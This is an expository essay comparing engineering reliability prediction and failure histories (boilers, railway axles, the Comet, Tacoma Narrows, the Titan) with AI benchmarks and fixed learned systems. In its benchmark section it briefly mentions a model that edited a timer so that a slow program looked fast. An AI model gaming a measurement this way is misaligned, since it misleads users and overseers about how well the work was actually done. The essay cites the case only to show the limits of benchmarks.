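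This procedure needs information that engineers often lack. Models for chips can require details of a manufacturer's defects and production yield, which companies keep secret. According to *Assessment of External Reliability Data Sources and Reliability Predictions of Complex Systems* (Kosempel, 2018), suppliers rarely have failure data for specific mechanisms readily available, so engineers must run accelerated life tests, which take time and money. The loads in service may also be uncertain.

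Combining the results is hard too. Using the shortest predicted life for the whole system is only an approximation, because real lives vary. If solder and contacts both last about 12 years on average, the first failure will tend to come before 12 years. One event, such as a power surge, can also destroy several parts at once. An analysis that leaves out a failure mechanism predicts too long a life, but in a system with thousands of parts, engineers usually have to limit the full analysis to the most critical ones.

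The evidence that physics of failure predicts better is thinner than the evidence against the handbook. Peter and colleagues give no matching table of physics-of-failure predictions and field results. In one favourable test, engineers improved their predictions of the failure of a helicopter gear with a deliberately planted crack by combining sensor readings with a damage model. But they knew which mechanism was at work and could watch its effects, which made the task easier than predicting the life of a new circuit board before it enters service.

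### The case for the handbook

The handbook's defenders can point out that critics fault it for claims it never made. The last full edition, the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), limits its rates to the devices and conditions behind the data, and warns users never to treat a prediction as the reliability they will see in the field. It recommends using predictions to compare designs, find the parts that contribute most to failure and decide where a backup is necessary. In its worked example, microcircuits account for 40% of the total predicted failure rate, so they are an obvious place to look for improvements. *The history of reliability prediction* (Denson, 1998) argues that predictions had served engineers well for five decades as part of a wider reliability programme.

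This defence works only if the errors are similar for the designs being compared. The radios and the Army survey show that they were not similar across manufacturers. Predictions for two versions of one board from the same factory would share more of their errors, but neither study tested that narrower use. Even then, a design change can improve the prediction while making the equipment worse, as the Comanche's cooling shows. The Department of Defense itself cautions that people who see the prediction only as a target can usually meet it without improving the system.

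Hybrid methods are meant to keep the convenience of tables while correcting some of their faults. Quanterion, which helped run a Defense Department reliability centre, released one called 217Plus to fill the gap left when the department stopped updating its handbook. It adds the contributions of different stresses instead of multiplying everything together, and adjusts the total for the quality of design, manufacture and management. It also lets engineers combine a prediction with test or field results. In a simple version, a prediction of 5 failures per million hours might be given the same weight as a million hours of testing. If a test of that length produced 12 failures, the revised estimate would be 17 failures in two million hours, or 8.5 per million.

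Peter and colleagues reply that 217Plus still relies on constant failure rates and that nobody has shown it to be more accurate. In their own comparison, they rate FIDES, a French method, more favorably, crediting it with identifying failure mechanisms and accounting for materials. McLeish, in *Enhancing MIL-HDBK-217 Reliability Predictions with Physics of Failure Methods*, describes a third option, which is to add physics-of-failure methods to the military handbook.

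Past failure rates can be excellent evidence if they come from the right population. Pandian and colleagues, who want engineers to abandon the handbook, still regard field data on the same item in the same operating environment as the ideal basis for a prediction. Kosempel also recommends the traditional approach when accurate and relevant records exist. Physics of failure is worth its extra cost when the part is new, the conditions have changed or a failure would be especially serious. The Army barred the handbook from its requests for bids, but 80% of respondents to a 2008 survey still used it, and a standards catalogue entry, Intertek Inform's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (2022), lists it as current.

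### Is an AI benchmark score a handbook rate?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare AI models. If a language model fails 100 of 1,000 programming tasks, it scores 90%, a failure rate of 10%. This rate resembles a handbook rate because it summarises failures in a past set of tasks, and evaluators can calculate it without knowing why the model failed any of them.

A benchmark failure rate can be adjusted for a different mix of tasks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 benchmark tasks were routine and the model failed 2% of them, while the other 200 were unusual and it failed 42%. Its overall failure rate was 10%, but a customer whose work is half routine and half unusual should expect 22%. This correction works like a handbook multiplier, and it holds only if the customer's tasks resemble the ones in the benchmark. It would not have helped with the model that edited a timer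 to make a slow program look fast. If no benchmark task had given the model access to the timer, the score contained no information about what it would do with that access.

Benchmark scores are better than the handbook in one respect, because evaluators can test the exact model customers will use, whereas a handbook rate pools parts from many makers. The scores are worse in other respects. Many handbook figures came from equipment in real service, while researchers usually choose or write benchmark tasks themselves. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so if one copy fails a task, the others probably will too. An operator with 1,000 copies could therefore see no failures for months and then hundreds in a day, when a new kind of request arrives.

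Running the benchmark under more conditions would help, but the result could still be only a curve fitted to past failures. The Paris law is also a fitted curve, but stress intensity lets engineers apply results from a laboratory specimen to a wing fitting. To predict failures on unfamiliar work, AI researchers would need a comparable quantity that they could measure for any task, and the failure rate would have to be the same wherever that quantity was the same.

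## How did engineers discover the failure mechanisms they rely on?

Engineers learned which quantities to measure, such as stress range and crack length, largely by investigating accidents they could not at first explain. This often took decades, during which people kept using the machines and many believed a wrong explanation of the failures.

### Steam boilers

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode, but his patent expired in 1800 and other builders soon raised the pressure. On 8 September 1803 a boiler blew up at Greenwich. *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005) quotes the historian Richard Hills, who writes that the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels, and that a labourer stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve.

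Steamboats brought the same danger to passengers. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells their history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers knew much about how steam behaved in the engine's cylinder, but little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it. They fitted safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions became more common. The designers did not understand boilers well enough to make these devices effective. They had also assumed that operators would be careful, but an owner could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

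In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure engines from steamboats. The House had virtually no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the resolution died. That year Philadelphia mechanics and manufacturers founded the Franklin Institute, which in 1830 began a long study of explosions. The US government paid for the apparatus with its first research grant for technology.

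One popular theory was that water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen, which then exploded. The institute's committee injected water into an overheated experimental boiler and found no hydrogen. It also slowly raised the pressure in small closed cylinders until they burst, and found that they could burst violently, so ordinary steam pressure was enough to explain the explosions. The committee published guidelines for building boilers and asked Congress to regulate them. Wrong theories still survived. *Boiler Explosions*, an index of old trade articles, includes an 1872 article that was still arguing against "explosive electricity".

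The first federal steamboat safety law, in 1838, did not reduce boiler explosions. In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a stronger law, which appointed boiler inspectors and denied papers to passenger steamboats that did not comply. The Treasury Department also introduced a new safety device, the Evans guard, which engineers strongly resisted (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). Congress acted before the science was complete, since nobody understood the dynamics of steam generation until well after 1850.

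Historians disagree about how much the law achieved. Leveson credits it with correcting the problems of steamboat boilers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, confirms a dramatic initial drop after 1852, but finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning. It suggests that the government's research may have helped more than its rules. No such federal law covered boilers on land. By 1905 boiler explosions were killing 383 people a year in the United States and 14 in Britain, which had enforced high standards. These figures are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country.

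### Railway axles

The weight on a railway axle bends it slightly, so each turn stretches and then squeezes every point on its surface. Each turn is therefore a load cycle. *A History of Fatigue* (Schütz, 1996) reports that a locomotive axle broke near Versailles on 8 May 1842, in an accident that killed about 60 people. By 1854, a member of Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers had seen a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of broken axles.

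The breakages were puzzling because designers had kept the stresses within the elastic range, in which metal springs back to its original shape. Some engineers believed that vibration had turned the iron crystalline, partly because the broken surfaces looked grainy. Others blamed the earth's magnetism. August Wöhler, who managed a Prussian railway's rolling stock, later wrote that people had resorted to these "dark notions" before accepting that the axles were too weak.

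Operators of horse-drawn mail coaches already scheduled axle maintenance by distance travelled. Schütz cites a French book of 1853 in which some coaches got new axles after 60,000 km, while others had theirs inspected after 70,000 km and any cracks welded. Operators could set these distances from experience with coaches, but they could not use that experience to work out the right distance for a railway axle under a different load.

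Wöhler started by measuring the loads on railway axles. He fitted railway cars with a lever that scratched a record of the axle's bending onto a zinc plate, and collected measurements over 22,000 km. He then bent an axle with a known force to find what load each scratch represented. The largest loads were about a third higher than the load on a stationary axle.

Wöhler expected the bearing surfaces of an axle to wear out after about 200,000 miles. Loads as high as the ones he had recorded occurred less than once a mile, so an axle that could survive 200,000 of them would last long enough. He had no fatigue tests yet, so at first he had to guess what load an axle could survive that many times. From 1860 he published the results of tests in which machines bent axles and smaller specimens over and over until they broke. In 1870 he concluded that repeated stresses can break metal even if each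 one is below its static strength, and that the range of the stress matters more than its peak. Later engineers plotted his results as the first stress-life curves.

Wöhler's work was slow to gain acceptance. When he proposed official strength requirements for iron and steel, German and Austrian steelmakers protested. In 1887 English newspapers were still reporting the "most serious railway accident of the week", and many of these accidents began with fatigue in axles, couplings or rails. It was 1910 before the American engineer O. H. Basquin described the stress-life curve with a simple power law, and he took most of his constants from Wöhler's old tests.

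Railways had a rule for designing against fatigue more than thirty years before anyone had seen how it began inside the metal. In 1903 two British researchers, Ewing and Humfrey, saw bands of slipped metal on the surface of specimens that had been bent repeatedly. Schütz considers this probably the first metallurgical description of fatigue. *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles* (Smith and Hillmansen, 2004) calls the understanding gained from the early accidents phenomenological, meaning that engineers knew when axles would break but not what happened inside them.

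### The Comet airliner

In May 1952 the de Havilland Comet became the first jet to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its cabin pressure was up to 8.25 psi above the pressure outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Engineers already knew about fatigue, but they worried mainly about wings, because gusts load a wing many times in a flight while a cabin goes through only one main pressure cycle. De Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical rules, both believed that a cabin able to survive twice its working pressure would not fail by fatigue in service, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

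In 1953, new proposals for repeated-pressure tests led de Havilland to pressurise the front section of a Comet cabin again and again. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. The Comet's planned life was about 10,000 flights, so the company took the result as proof of an ample margin.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board considered many causes, including fatigue in the wing, and judged fire the most likely. The airline modified its Comets to guard against every cause the committee had imagined. Flights resumed on 23 March, when nobody expected to recover much of the wreckage. On 8 April another Comet crashed near Naples. The accident happened at about the same height as the first and after about the same time in the air. The government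 withdrew the Comet's certificate.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, took over the investigation. Its staff put a Comet's fuselage in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped extra water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a bursting cabin would tear without flying apart. With air, the cabin would have burst like a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence. This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more. The tear started at a window corner. Measurements near a matching window then indicated a stress of more than 40,000 psi at the corner. De Havilland had estimated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of metal.

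The 1953 test had been misleading for at least two reasons. A stiff bulkhead closed off the test section near the windows and changed the stresses around them. The company had also taken the same section to double pressure before the repeated-load test. This probably stretched the metal at the window corners and left it in compression, which slows cracking just as a single heavy load on a cracked part does. British rules changed in July 1956 to require a repeated-load test on a complete cabin that had not been through earlier strength tests, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

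The tank test showed that fatigue could destroy a Comet, but did not prove that it had destroyed the Elba and Naples aircraft. The tank aircraft had lasted 3,060 flights, the Elba aircraft 1,290 and the Naples aircraft 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a typical life. The RAE replied that the lives of nominally identical structures can differ by a factor of nine at such high stresses, and that these three differed by a factor of little more than three.

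The wreckage from Elba made the case much stronger. By the end of August 1954, the Royal Navy had helped to recover about 70% of the aircraft, using underwater television cameras. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof that showed signs of fatigue at a bolt hole next to the corner of a window. Paint marks showed that pieces of the cabin had struck the wings before the wings broke, so the cabin had burst first. At Naples, the searchers could not salvage any wreckage, and the minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about the cause (Hansard, 1955).

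### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

After the Comet, engineers came to rely on damage-tolerant design. On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the crew landed the aircraft with everyone else alive. The design should have limited the damage to about 40 inches, according to the NASA abstract *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*.

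Glue and rivets held together the overlapping skin panels of this 737. *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988* reports that the bonding had been done badly and failed. Sharp edges at the rivet holes then concentrated the stress, and cracks started at many neighbouring holes. The designers had not considered such widespread fatigue damage. A tear can stop when it reaches sound metal, but here the metal ahead was already cracked. The aircraft had also made almost 90,000 take-offs on short flights between islands (Los Angeles Times, 1988), and each flight had pressurised the cabin.

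Unlike the Comet's engineers, those responsible for the 737 knew about the weak point. Boeing had found problems with the bonding early in production and later proposed inspecting all of these joints, but the FAA made only some of the inspections compulsory. The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Aloha's failure to find the damage. It also criticised the FAA for not requiring all the inspections, and noted that neither Boeing nor the FAA had produced a complete repair. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that one passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not tell the crew before take-off.

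The FAA and the industry then started a programme for ageing aircraft. They moved from repeatedly inspecting known trouble spots on old airliners towards replacing or modifying the structure at a set age. Researchers working for the Department of Transportation built sample joints to study how the small cracks formed and whether a proposed repair would stop them. In 1991 Congress told the FAA to have older airliners and their maintenance records inspected. The FAA did not require manufacturers to set a limit of validity on an aircraft's flights or hours until 2010, 22 years after the accident.

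### What made it possible to learn

Physical evidence made a large difference. The two Comet accidents probably resulted from the same failure, but investigators established the cause only for the one whose wreckage was recovered. Investigators also needed more than one example of what had broken. Wöhler could destroy as many axles as he needed, and the RAE had another Comet to test in the tank. After the Aloha accident, the airline examined its other ageing 737s for similar cracks.

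A test is useful only if it reproduces the conditions of the failure. De Havilland and the RAE both pressurised Comet cabins thousands of times, but de Havilland's test gave a life almost six times as long as the RAE's. The first Comet committee included people from de Havilland, whose designers still thought their 18,000 test cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin. It helped that the RAE was independent and free to test the cabin again. The court found no wilful neglect and judged that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for its time.

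Terrible as the losses were in all these cases, people could still investigate and try again. Steamboats killed thousands over three decades while the country kept using them, and the British government could ground the Comet after the second crash. The designs also changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful. Basquin could use Wöhler's figures decades later because engineers were still loading steel and iron in similar ways, and what the RAE learned about window corners applied to any pressurised metal cabin.

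AI developers have some of these advantages. They can run exact copies of a model as often as they like, and a good log can preserve more evidence of a failure than wreckage does. But they often replace a model within months, and a lesson about one model may not hold for the next.

### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson drew on the history of boilers because she thought engineers were repeating it. They were putting software in charge of dangerous equipment before they understood how software failed, again under economic pressure. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operation, with software checks. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company put hardware safety devices back.

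Leveson also found a counterpart to the lead plugs in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where it protects against random breakdowns in identical parts. It works for software only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs, and Leveson cites a series of experiments that cast doubt on whether they do. Most computerised commercial aircraft systems of the time used the method anyway, supposedly to achieve extremely high reliability.

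Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical inventor who responded to the dangers of high voltage by developing safety devices, to that of Watt, whose campaign against high-pressure steam only delayed it somewhat in Britain. She accepted computers in dangerous systems but recommended simple software designs that engineers could check thoroughly. A Canadian nuclear shutdown system had about 6,000 lines of code, while the one proposed for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 and combined shutdown with control. She also wanted more experiments on whether programming methods worked. She argued that learning by trial and error was slow and that computers were starting to control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous.

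The boiler and axle histories support Leveson's call for caution more strongly than her call for deeper science. Congress reduced steamboat explosions before anyone fully understood steam generation, and Wöhler set safe stresses for axles before anyone had used a microscope to see fatigue begin. Partial knowledge was enough because they knew which load to limit and could apply it in a test until something broke. Software has no such single load. Leveson traced software errors to how people reason when they design programs, and she complained that few researchers were studying that.

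## When has a new failure mechanism surprised a mature field?

Years of success with a design can lead engineers into a failure they did not expect. In a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents, British civil engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker drew attention to a few large metal bridges that had collapsed even though their designers had followed accepted methods and provided the strength those methods required. According to Sean Brady, a forensic engineer who has reviewed the study, Sibly and Walker blamed the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in early bridges of a given type had grown as the bridges got larger, until it caused one to collapse.

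The weight of a beam is a simple example. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the cross-section by only four, so the stress from the beam's own weight doubles. If that stress uses up 2% of a small beam's strength, it uses up 20% in a copy ten times as large, and a copy fifty times as large breaks under its own weight. According to an article from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), Galileo knew of large ships and obelisks that had broken after their builders carefully scaled them up from smaller ones.

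The earliest of the bridges crossed the River Dee in England. Founders rarely cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so engineers bolted several end to end and braced them with wrought-iron ties. They thought the ties added reserve strength, but the ties also squeezed and bent the beams. The Dee Bridge, the longest of its type at almost 100 feet, collapsed in 1847. The government inspector had disliked the design. Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University, writes in American Scientist (2004) that the inspector virtually admitted passing it because so many similar bridges seemed to work.

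### Tacoma Narrows

John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, knew in the 1850s that wind could wreck a suspension bridge. He and his contemporaries stiffened their decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers had probably stopped thinking about the danger, and they gradually left the stiffening out.

Leon Moisseiff's bridge over the Tacoma Narrows in Washington State took narrow, light construction further than any other bridge. It was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and each foot of its deck weighed less than a fifth as much. The deck moved up and down in the wind while workers were building it. On 7 November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, the wind reached 42 miles an hour and the deck began to twist, tilting up to 45 degrees each way. Most of the main span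 fell about an hour later.

*The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), a federal board's report, found that the bridge could safely carry every static load that designers normally considered. Wind had destroyed much lighter and shorter suspension bridges before, the board wrote, but nobody had realised that it could do the same to one so large. STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints the board's conclusions.

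The exact mechanism took longer to settle. Physics teachers long used the collapse as an example of resonance, in which wind pushes in time with a bridge's natural swing. Physics Today reports that later authors have rejected that explanation. A more recent one is flutter, in which the twisting deck draws energy from a steady wind. Engineers replaced the bridge before there was an agreed explanation. The new bridge opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep, much like the older bridges, and still carries traffic.

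### Do bridges fail every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker singled out collapses in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and about 1970, roughly 30 years apart. They suggested that 30 years might be long enough for a new generation of engineers to lose touch with what the last one knew, but they offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

From this, Petroski suggested in the early 1990s that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to the towers. Designers were making these bridges much longer, and some of the cables were vibrating unexpectedly.

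No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed by 2004. Petroski instead counted two footbridges as failures: the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, which closed on its opening day in 1999, and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed three days after it opened in 2000. Each step a person takes pushes slightly sideways as well as down. On these long, light bridges, the frequency of the sideways pushes was close to the bridge's natural frequency. Once the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. A test in which 150 people danced on the Paris bridge before it opened had not exposed the problem. Road bridges in Auckland and San Francisco had already swayed sideways under crowds, but footbridge designers generally treated those cases as anomalies.

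The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's account of how success leads designers to go too far. They are weaker evidence for the timing, because neither bridge fell. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded that bridge because its steel connecting plates were too small, so the collapse did not involve a new type of behaviour. A forecast is very hard to get wrong if the date can slip by seven years, the type of bridge can change and a temporary closure counts as a failure.

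The pattern also depends on which failures are counted. Five famous collapses are a small selection from 143 accidents, and ordinary bridge failures have other causes. Engineers Ireland describes a US database in which 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded, had almost twice as many failures as any other year. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) examined 23 major accidents and found that the main causes were various human errors. Forgetting the limits of a design method is also a human error, so the two studies are compatible, but errors need not occur at regular intervals.

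A failure mechanism can surprise a mature field in at least three ways. It may be unknown to science. It may be known in other parts or materials but not expected in this one. Or engineers may know that it can affect this kind of product but have tested their models only under milder or different conditions. The Tacoma Narrows collapse was a surprise of the third kind, because wind had already destroyed suspension bridges, but only small ones.

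### Tin whiskers

Tin whiskers are thin crystals that grow out of tin plating on electronic parts and can cause a short circuit if they touch a neighbouring conductor. Engineers had noticed them by 1946, according to NASA's *Re-emergence of an Old Problem with Potentially Catastrophic Consequences*, but exactly how they form is still unknown, according to another NASA page. However, Brusse calls the phenomenon "reasonably well understood" in *Tin Whiskers*. Many researchers believe that whiskers relieve stress inside the plating. Engineers know that pure tin is risky, but they have no accepted law for predicting when a whisker will grow.

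Tin whiskers have been hard to study experimentally. A case study titled *Tin Whiskers* reports that they have started growing as late as twenty years after plating, so a meaningful experiment could last decades. Researchers also could not control all the important variables, because they did not know which ones were important.

Whiskers surprised engineers a second time in spacecraft. In air, a whisker melts like a fuse at a current of roughly 10 to 50 thousandths of an ampere, which often ends the short circuit. In 1992 engineers first reported that a whisker in a vacuum can instead vaporise and form a plasma, an electrically conducting gas. Tin from the plating feeds the plasma, which can carry more than 200 amperes. NASA lists several commercial satellites whose control processors reportedly failed because whiskers had grown on tin-plated relays. Each satellite carried a spare processor,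 but a spare gives little protection if whiskers can grow on its relays too.

Scientists did not know about whisker growth when it first caused trouble, and they can still only partly explain it. Engineers already knew that arcs were a hazard, but had not studied them in the conditions found in space. Even what engineers did know about whiskers has not always reached the people who needed it. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2000) notes that spacecraft were still failing from a well-known phenomenon, and advises continuous checks on suppliers' plating. Leidecker and Brusse (2006) add in *Tin Whiskers*, a briefing for the Space Shuttle programme, that they knew of numerous other cases, many of which they did not have permission to publish.

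### Cracks in French reactors

In late 2021, EDF, which operates France's nuclear power stations, found signs of cracking in pipes that inject cooling water into its Civaux 1 reactor in an emergency. The ten-yearly checks that found them were designed to detect thermal fatigue, which is cracking caused by repeated temperature changes. EDF cut out sections of pipe, and its laboratory found stress corrosion instead, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2*, by the French nuclear regulator, ASN. In stress corrosion, tension and a chemical environment together open cracks that neither would cause alone.

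This mechanism had already affected other components in French reactors, according to ASN, but nobody expected it in these pipes because engineers considered their stainless steel resistant. The material is only one of three factors that combine to cause the cracking, along with the stress and the surrounding fluid, according to a presentation at a meeting of the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2024). A steel that resists corrosion in one pipe may crack in another that is under more stress.

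EDF came to blame the layout of the pipes. In some layouts, warm water settles above cold water instead of mixing with it. EDF concluded that this put high stress on U-shaped sections of pipe and cracked the elbows next to the welds, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The problem was worst in France's 1,450-megawatt reactors and some of its 1,300-megawatt ones. The older 900-megawatt design was less sensitive, perhaps because its pipes run differently, according to IRSN (2026), France's technical institute for nuclear safety. If so, engineers introduced the problem when they changed the layout, even though they did not switch to a weaker steel.

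EDF shut down the 12 reactors it considered most at risk and inspected them. By the end of June 2023 it had done more than 200 laboratory analyses and 500 ultrasonic tests. Pipe layout did not explain all the cracking. Some repaired welds were also prone to it, possibly because of stress left by the repair. The 2024 presentation still described the root cause as "very difficult to understand". Inspectors also found thermal fatigue cracks at two other reactors, Penly 2 and Cattenom 3, in pipes that EDF considered susceptible to stress corrosion, according to a notice reproduced by Laka, a Dutch nuclear archive.

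### The Titan submersible

Most submersibles that carry people to great depths have spherical hulls of steel or titanium. OceanGate, an American company, built the *Titan* around a cylinder of carbon fibre and resin, with a titanium dome at each end. It used the craft to take passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, where the water pressure is more than 5,500 pounds per square inch. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded during a descent, killing all five people on board.

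OceanGate did not know how many dives the hull could survive, so it relied on monitoring. Acoustic sensors picked up sounds of damage, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure. In July 2022, at the end of the *Titan*'s 80th dive, people heard a loud bang. An investigator told a hearing that two kinds of sensor recorded it and that the hull behaved differently afterwards (Fortune, 2024). NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated, and that the company should have taken the *Titan* out of service immediately. OceanGate misread the data and kept diving. The hull suffered more damage, of unknown origin, after dive 82, and it failed on dive 88.

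The US Coast Guard also found that OceanGate should have analysed the 2022 data and acted on it, according to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*. Instead, the company did no preventive maintenance and stored the submersible badly before the next season. The Jerusalem Post reports that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, who piloted the last dive, had set all the alarm thresholds himself.

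The mechanism was known, but OceanGate used carbon fibre outside any validated range. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) notes that separated layers are a known cause of local buckling. Specialists had warned the company that carbon fibre was unproven under compression at such depths. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the company never checked whether the finished cylinder had the properties assumed in the design. OceanGate had replaced an earlier carbon-fibre cylinder after finding damage in 2019, so it had direct evidence that such a hull could deteriorate quickly.

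Without testing similar hulls to destruction, engineers could not calculate from a change in strain how many safe dives remained, but they could still have treated the change as a reason to stop. OceanGate had also never shown that the acoustic alarm would sound early enough for the craft to surface. The descent to the *Titanic* took about two and a half hours, so a few minutes' warning near the bottom would have been too short.

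### The MD-11 at Louisville

The MD-11 that crashed at Louisville in November 2025 failed by fatigue, which aircraft engineers understand better than almost any other mechanism. Boeing knew that the bearing races in its engine mounts could crack but misjudged the consequences. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that at a hearing in May 2026, the NTSB showed an animation in which the bearing race cracked first and other parts of the mount followed.

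UPS inspected the mount less often than Boeing's 2011 letter to operators recommended, but that probably did not matter in this case. The letter included the bearing in visual inspections normally done every 60 months, according to an NTSB text translated in Austrian Wings' *Absturz der MD-11F von UPS* (2026). Even at that interval, the next inspection would not have been due until October 2026, almost a year after the crash. Mechanics lubricated the bearings 17 days before the accident, according to Infobae's *La Junta Nacional de Seguridad en el Transporte dijo que Boeing sabía* (2026), but lubrication is a separate task from checking whether a bearing's race has split.

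The lugs that held the bearing were not due for a detailed inspection for more than 8,000 flights. If engineers had calculated that limit assuming a sound bearing, it no longer applied once the race broke and changed the loads on the lugs. In that case, the surprise was a known mechanism acting under conditions the model didn't cover. This explanation is provisional because the NTSB had not announced a probable cause by July 2026. After the crash, the FAA grounded the MD-11 and closely related aircraft. Inspectors then found bearing problems on other aircraft, and UPS retired its MD-11s.

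### How much a catalogue helps when the design changes

Stress corrosion, buckling and fatigue were in engineering textbooks long before they caused the failures of the French pipes, the *Titan* and the MD-11. Knowing the mechanism did not help much, because nobody had established how it would behave in the new pipe layout, the new hull or a mount with a broken bearing. A catalogue of known mechanisms gives good protection while a design stays within the conditions its entries are based on. Outside those conditions, it is mainly a list of things to check, and engineers need new tests to find out which of them matter. Checking every entry would still have missed whisker growth in the 1940s, because it was not yet in the catalogue.

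Some safeguards work even when engineers expect the wrong mechanism. Inspectors at Civaux were looking for thermal fatigue, but they found the stress corrosion because both mechanisms crack the pipe. The reactors' safety case also allowed for a break in one of these pipes, whatever the cause. However, a general inspection still has to come at the right time, and a backup must not share the weakness of the part it replaces.

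Engineers can also respond to a new kind of behaviour before it causes a disaster. As cable-stayed bridges grew longer, their cables began to shake, especially in wind and rain. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, cables ten inches thick swung by as much as four feet. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, and it stayed almost still while the cables around it swayed, so they fitted dampers to hundreds more without fully understanding the aerodynamics. Successes like this rarely lead to a public inquiry, so we can't tell from a list of famous failures how often engineers catch a problem in time. Petroski worried that the dampers had made bridge builders too confident that they could fix any new problem once it appeared.

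## How can a learned system fail when nothing in it wears out?

Computer programs and neural networks with fixed weights do not wear out with use. They still fail, but for different reasons than a metal fitting does, which changes the calculations engineers use to predict and protect against failures.

### Random and systematic failures

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, divides failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element", but they follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes both definitions and notes that the standard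 covers only systematic failures for software.

According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of a more general standard, IEC 61508. Ladkin (2018), in a message to a mailing list for safety engineers titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, writes that "random" in the general standard means roughly that the equipment breaks. Degradation mechanisms such as corrosion cause these failures. Nobody can tell when a particular part will fail, but the mechanisms work at fairly steady rates, so engineers can predict how many failures a large system will have. According to the standard, engineers cannot accurately predict the number of systematic failures, because the events that trigger them are hard to predict.

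Suppose a calendar program leaves out 29 February. Every copy will be wrong on that day in a leap year. Restarting the program or buying a new computer will not help, but a programmer can reproduce the failure at any time by setting the clock to that date. Some software failures only look random. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes two parts of a program that wrongly use the same variable at the same time. Whether the program fails depends on tiny differences in timing, but the cause is in its design.

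The computer itself can fail randomly. Radiation can flip a bit in its memory, which could change one of a network's weights. Parhizkar and colleagues class this as a hardware effect, and rewriting the memory corrects it.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Unlike wear, this randomness does not make failure more likely as the model gets older. With fixed weights and settings, the question determines the chance of a bad answer.

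*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* argues that learned systems have random errors too, because a model depends on which data it happened to be trained on. But these errors are random only in the statistical sense that a different sample of data would have produced a different model. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and every copy of the model has the same errors.

### How a fixed program can have a failure rate

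If a program always responds to the same input in the same way, its failure rate is how often it receives inputs that make it fail. A program that fails once in 1,000 uses does so because one in every 1,000 inputs it receives triggers a failure.

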